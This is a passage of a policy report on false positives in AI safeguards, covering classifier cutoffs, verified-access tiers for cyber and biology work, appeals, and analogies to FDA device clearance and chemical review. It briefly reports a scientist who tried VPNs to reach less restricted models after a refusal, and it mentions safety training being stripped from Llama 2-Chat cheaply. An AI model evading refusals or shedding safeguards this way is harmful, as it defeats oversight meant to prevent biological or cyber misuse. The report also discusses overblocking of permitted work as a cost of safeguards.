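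Anthropic says its new biology classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and the way it retrained the classifier makes that believable. It also says the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content, which it checked, but it gives no rate. To show the improvement, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same test requests and publish the share of harmless requests each one flags and the share of harmful requests each one catches. The harmful requests should include disguised attempts, because attackers won't word their requests like textbook questions.

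In a cybersecurity test published by Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a benchmark for exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, after an average of 27 steps. Nobody was trying to evade the classifier, so the result is little evidence of how well it would catch a determined attacker. Anthropic hasn't published how often the same classifier flags harmless programming work.

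## Exemptions, tiers of access, deadlines and appeals

A classifier that reads only the text of a request can't tell the hospital engineer from the criminal who sends the same words. A developer who knows which of them is asking can treat them differently without changing the cutoff for everyone else. Certifiers can also exempt whole classes of product, clear a new product because it resembles an old one, commit to a deadline, or hear appeals. Each of these measures avoids blocking some harmless models or requests but can also let harmful ones through in a new way.

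### Why identity checks help

Suppose one request in 100,000 from the general public is harmful, compared with one in a million from verified users, whose identity and job the developer has checked. Because harmful requests are ten times rarer among verified users, the expected-cost rule sets their likelihood-ratio cutoff ten times higher. With the bell curves from the earlier example (harmless requests centred on 0, harmful ones on 2), a developer who blocks the public's requests scoring above 0 should block verified users' requests only if they score above about 1.15.

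| Users | Cutoff | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmful requests answered, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 | 50% | 2% | 0.23 |
| Verified | 1.15 | 12% | 20% | 0.20 |

The classifier misses a much larger share of harmful requests from verified users than from the public, but verified users send so few that they get harmful answers at a slightly lower rate. This holds only if the checks keep out nine in ten of the people who would do harm. If they keep out half, verified users get about one harmful answer per million requests, more than four times the public's rate.

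### Verified access for security work

OpenAI started its cyber access programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its limited release of Claude Mythos, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both companies now take applications, OpenAI through its Daybreak programme and Anthropic under the rules in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

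| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting reports of flaws | Identity; a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks on networks, writing attack code | Stronger verification and a separate approval |
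| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Identity, a description of the work, login security |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Much the same as Daybreak Red | Proof of past security work, background checks on staff |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | A long review together with the US government |

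Some checks concern the person, and others make the account hard to steal, such as OpenAI's requirement that individuals own a hardware key that nobody can copy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can verify that a user has permission to attack a particular system, so Anthropic relies on in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance.

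The hospital engineer's request would probably fit Defense Access, which covers checking whether a flaw is real. But an administrator has to apply on behalf of the whole hospital, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. She needs an answer tonight, so the programme helps her only if the hospital applied before the crash.

Both companies warn that verified users may still be blocked from doing permitted work. Daybreak Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place on Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, though OpenAI says it is working to change that.

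### People the programmes leave out

Independent researchers can't apply for the tiers that cover writing attack code. Many of them earn their living from bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, and a company may not believe a report without working attack code.

A small firm that tests customers' networks faces more paperwork than a large one. If it has no accreditation and hasn't been credited with finding a published flaw, Anthropic requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A firm that has only one employee or opened six months ago can't meet these requirements. A firm that does meet them then needs a second approval for each service it sells, because its work is for customers.

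These documents are better evidence of competence than of good intentions. A patient criminal group could qualify by registering a company, hiring two certified testers and waiting a year, while an honest beginner would not.

Access is less certain for foreign users. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not qualify, including the laws of the country it operates in, the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access, and its military, intelligence or police customers. The December version omits this list, so a refused applicant has less information about the possible reasons. The American government takes part in every review for Specialized Access, which a foreign electricity company might reasonably dislike.

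Identity checks also exclude some people because they lack the right documents. Anthropic, for example, doesn't accept digital driving licences or temporary paper documents. Its cyber programme also requires most users to let the company keep their data to monitor for misuse, which some security teams can't allow because of promises to their own clients.

Money can reduce some of these disadvantages. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteers secure widely used open-source software. The credits pay for computing, but an unverified volunteer would still be subject to the ordinary safeguards.

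### Biologists, and credentials that prove too little

Access for biology is narrower and newer. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply by describing themselves and what they want to do. An older scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, accepts only select institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI concedes there that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

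In August 2026, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a biology access programme it was building with the US government. By late November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. A biologist between jobs has no obvious way to join OpenAI's schemes.

Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to its safeguards intervening. The average loss is small, but the loss could be large for virologists whose questions trigger the classifier.

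An identity check can confirm that a user is a scientist, but being a scientist is also weak proof that a request is harmless. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic flagged research by working scientists. One scientist, affiliated with a military research institute, asked for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused, the scientist tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from.

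The cases don't prove that any of the five meant harm. Anthropic withheld the names partly because exposure could damage legitimate research, and the same methods are also used in vaccine work. It banned some accounts and restricted other suspicious ones to older models. That restriction is also a tier of access, and an innocent scientist placed under it would want a way to have it lifted.

### Sorting models by tier as well as users

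*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that an independent body sort AI systems into three tiers. The first tier would be for learning. Anyone could use it anonymously, and developers could publish the weights. The second, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. The third would be for frontier systems. Only vetted organisations could use it, and nobody could download the weights.

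The body would rate each system on capability, autonomy, the field it serves, and its purpose and safety record. The system's tier is the highest that any of these four ratings indicates:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A weak model that can act for long periods without supervision would move towards the third tier. A developer can't avoid a high tier by calling the product educational.

This rule is good at catching a system that is dangerous in only one respect, but it adds up the false positives from each rating, just as failing a model on any one of several tests does. A system not yet shown to be safe may also be placed one tier higher until its developer supplies the evidence. Toh and Jain describe no way for a developer to contest a tier, though they acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some developers would publish weights anyway.

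### Medical devices: exemption, likeness and De Novo

The United States has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976. By the FDA's count, about 47% of devices are in class I (such as bandages), 43% in class II (such as powered wheelchairs), and 10% in class III (such as heart valves). About 95% of class I devices need no review before sale. Class III devices normally need full approval with clinical evidence.

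Most class II devices take a middle route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The company must show that its device has the same intended use as a "predicate", a similar device already lawfully on sale. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, counted about 13,200 such applications for class I and II devices in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, of which the FDA cleared 90%. Most needed no clinical trial. In fiscal year 2025 the standard fee was $24,335, compared with $540,783 for full approval.

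A harmless device that resembles no earlier one can't be cleared by likeness. Under the 1976 law such a device fell into class III automatically, so novelty alone could make it a false positive. In 1997 Congress created the De Novo route, which lets the FDA examine a new device and place it in class I or II. Until 2012 a company had to apply under 510(k) and be turned down before it could request De Novo review.

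A De Novo decision also creates a predicate for later devices. In 2018 the FDA used this route to authorize IDx-DR, an AI system that screens photographs of diabetic patients' eyes without a doctor interpreting them. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with significant eye damage and 89.5% of those without. A competitor can now try to show that its product is equivalent to IDx-DR, for about a seventh of the De Novo fee.

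### Metal-on-metal hips

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold an artificial hip called the ASR XL, in which a metal ball moved in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial because it was similar to devices already on the market. Wear released metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue in some patients, and surgeons had to operate again. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Data from England and Wales suggested that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. The British benchmark at the time allowed 10% within ten years.

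Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the implant's predicates back more than five decades. Each step could look small, but the final design differed greatly from the early ones, some of which surgeons had already abandoned. Metal-on-metal hips were officially class III, but Congress had let device types already on sale in 1976 keep using the likeness route until the FDA required full applications. It didn't complete that step for these hips until 2016.

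National registries in Australia and Britain, which record how long implants last, revealed the problem. The United States had no comparable registry when the hip went on sale.

Clearing devices for their similarity to older ones has a better record than this case suggests. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 71% of the 113 most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved cleared devices and 19% involved fully approved ones. But the FDA clears thousands of devices a year and approves a few dozen, so a typical cleared device was probably less likely to be recalled than an approved one. This is what one would hope, since cleared devices are mostly simpler. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine still recommended replacing this route, because similarity to an older device shows that a new one is safe only if someone has established that the older one was safe.

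### A model slightly changed from a certified one

Exempting models that closely resemble ones already reviewed would spare AI developers many tests. Developers update models several times a year, and a full review of every update would delay mostly harmless changes. Under such an exemption, GPT-5.3-Codex, which an outside tester found materially similar to its predecessor, might have kept its predecessor's lower rating. That would have avoided a false positive if the lower rating was right, but repeated a mistake if it was wrong.

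The certifier would first have to define what makes two models alike, and comparing their weights is a poor way to decide. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model but differ in what they will help people do. A sensible comparison would cover the safeguards, the tools connected to the model and the form of release, and would include rerunning the main danger tests on the new version.

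The certifier should compare every update with the last fully tested model. As the hip implants also show, small changes add up, and measuring each model's uplift only against its predecessor would miss the total increase. If the original certificate later turns out to be wrong, the certifier should reopen every clearance that relied on it, so it needs to record which earlier model each clearance cited.

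A De Novo route would suit a new kind of narrow model, such as a large model of ocean currents, that trips a broad trigger. After examining the first such model thoroughly, the certifier could define a low-risk class and the conditions for staying in it. The first developer would bear most of the expense, so a government that wants such classes might have to pay for the first test.

### When the certifier doesn't answer in time

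The United States has tried both default approval and mandatory review for new chemicals. Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hadn't acted within 90 days, which let chemicals through unexamined. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2005 that only about 15% of companies' notices included health or safety test data, so the EPA often had little evidence to use against a chemical. Since 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on each new chemical before production starts. The GAO found in 2023 that the EPA met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time, which delayed harmless chemicals.

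British planning law treats silence more like a refusal. If a council hasn't decided on a small building project within eight weeks, the applicant still can't start building but can appeal to a national inspector. The appeal helps only if the inspector has time and expertise that the council lacks.

The American AI Security Act would treat a model as approved if the certifier didn't respond by the deadline. A better rule for AI might depend on whether the release can be undone. Once the deadline passed, a developer could release a hosted model with safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model would have to wait but could appeal. Release by default makes sense only if the developer has submitted complete test results, since otherwise a company gains by sending too little for the certifier to judge.

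Applicants to the access programmes who hear nothing have to keep waiting. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but in December it was running late because of demand. In the meantime, it grants a lower tier of access to applicants who qualify for it. Specialized Access has no target time for decisions.

### Contesting a decision

A developer or user who wants to overturn a decision needs to know the criteria and the reasons, and needs a review by someone other than the original decision-maker. For a capability test, the review should include a second test, because rereading the first score won't reveal a badly designed experiment.

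| Decision | Published criteria? | Reasons? | Who looks again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation under Executive Order 14409 | No | Not required | Nobody |
| EU designation of a model as a systemic risk | Yes | Yes | The Commission after six months, or the EU courts |
| OpenAI's refusal of Daybreak access | In part | OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks | Some applicants can retry; support staff can't overrule |
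| Anthropic's refusal of cyber access | Mostly | Not promised | Anthropic, on a new application after seven days |
| FDA's refusal to clear a medical device | Yes | Yes | An FDA supervisor, then the courts |

Under the EU procedure, a developer who asks the Commission to reconsider a designation must give reasons that have arisen since it was made. A developer who thinks the Commission misread the original tests would have to go to court. Such complaints are easier to make under the FDA's medical device procedure, which gives a company 30 days to ask for a supervisor's review. The FDA must then answer within about 45 days, or within 30 days of a meeting if the company asks for one.

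Reapplying to the company that refused you is quick, but it isn't much of an appeal. An applicant who doesn't know what was wrong may send the same weak evidence again. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access while correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but they had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

Users who already have access can contest individual blocks. In an approval email that Fintable (2026) published, Anthropic offers a form for reporting suspected false positives and promises that staff will review the block. OpenAI asks users to send the error message, the time and the request ID. Staff can use these details to find the request, and a mistaken block can then be used to train the next classifier.

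Organisations may also want to contest decisions about who gets a model early. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Executive Order 14409 provides no criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive covered models before the public does. The federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualifies and, if rejected, name the criterion it thinks officials misapplied.

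Appeals are biased toward passing models, because developers contest flags and never contest passes. Retesting can increase this bias. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, and its developer may try three times and keep the best result, it has a 49% chance of passing. A certifier can safely allow a second test if it pools both results instead of using only the latest.

### Changing the threshold

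Each appeal corrects one case. If many succeed for the same reason, the threshold is probably set wrong, and someone needs the authority and the incentive to change it.

California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review each year, from 2027, whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers still make sense, and to recommend changes to the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. Lawmakers can ignore the department's recommendations, as Congress for a while ignored requests to fix the lead limits.

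The FDA has more freedom with devices. At least every five years it must list the types that no longer need a 510(k) review, and in July 2017 it exempted about 1,000 class II types at once. It considers whether a type has a history of causing harm, whether experts understand what makes it safe, and whether users would notice a dangerous change before it hurt anyone. Few frontier models would pass the last two tests today, but a narrow model with several years of use without incident might.

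AI companies can revise their own thresholds at any time. This lets them correct a mistake in weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, but it also lets them loosen a rule just before it would block a launch. A company could make such changes easier to trust by publishing the old and new wording, the evidence for the change, and how its recent models would have fared under each version.

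As with drugs, the people harmed by a wrong approval are easier to see than those harmed by a wrong refusal, so a regulator who responds only to incidents will keep tightening the threshold. To learn when to loosen it, the regulator has to deliberately collect evidence about false positives.

### A checklist for finding false positives

- Does the certifier publish how many models it tested and held back and how many requests it blocked, along with the totals those numbers come from?
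- Does someone independent re-examine a random sample of flags? If reviewers read 400 blocked requests and judge 380 harmless, the true share is probably between 93% and 97%.
- Does the certifier check what it passes? Harmful requests are too rare for a random sample to find, so testers have to insert their own and count how many get through.
- For each decision, does it keep the model version, test conditions, score, cutoff and reasons, so that another tester could repeat the work?
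- If it clears a model by likeness, does it record which fully tested model it used for comparison?
- Does it record how long applications and appeals take and how many succeed, with separate figures for individuals, small firms and foreign applicants?
- Can someone who didn't make the original decision overturn it, and by what date?
- Who can change the threshold, when is the next review, and what result would lead them to raise it?
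- When the certifier discovers a mistake, does it find the other people and models affected and restore their access without making them apply again?
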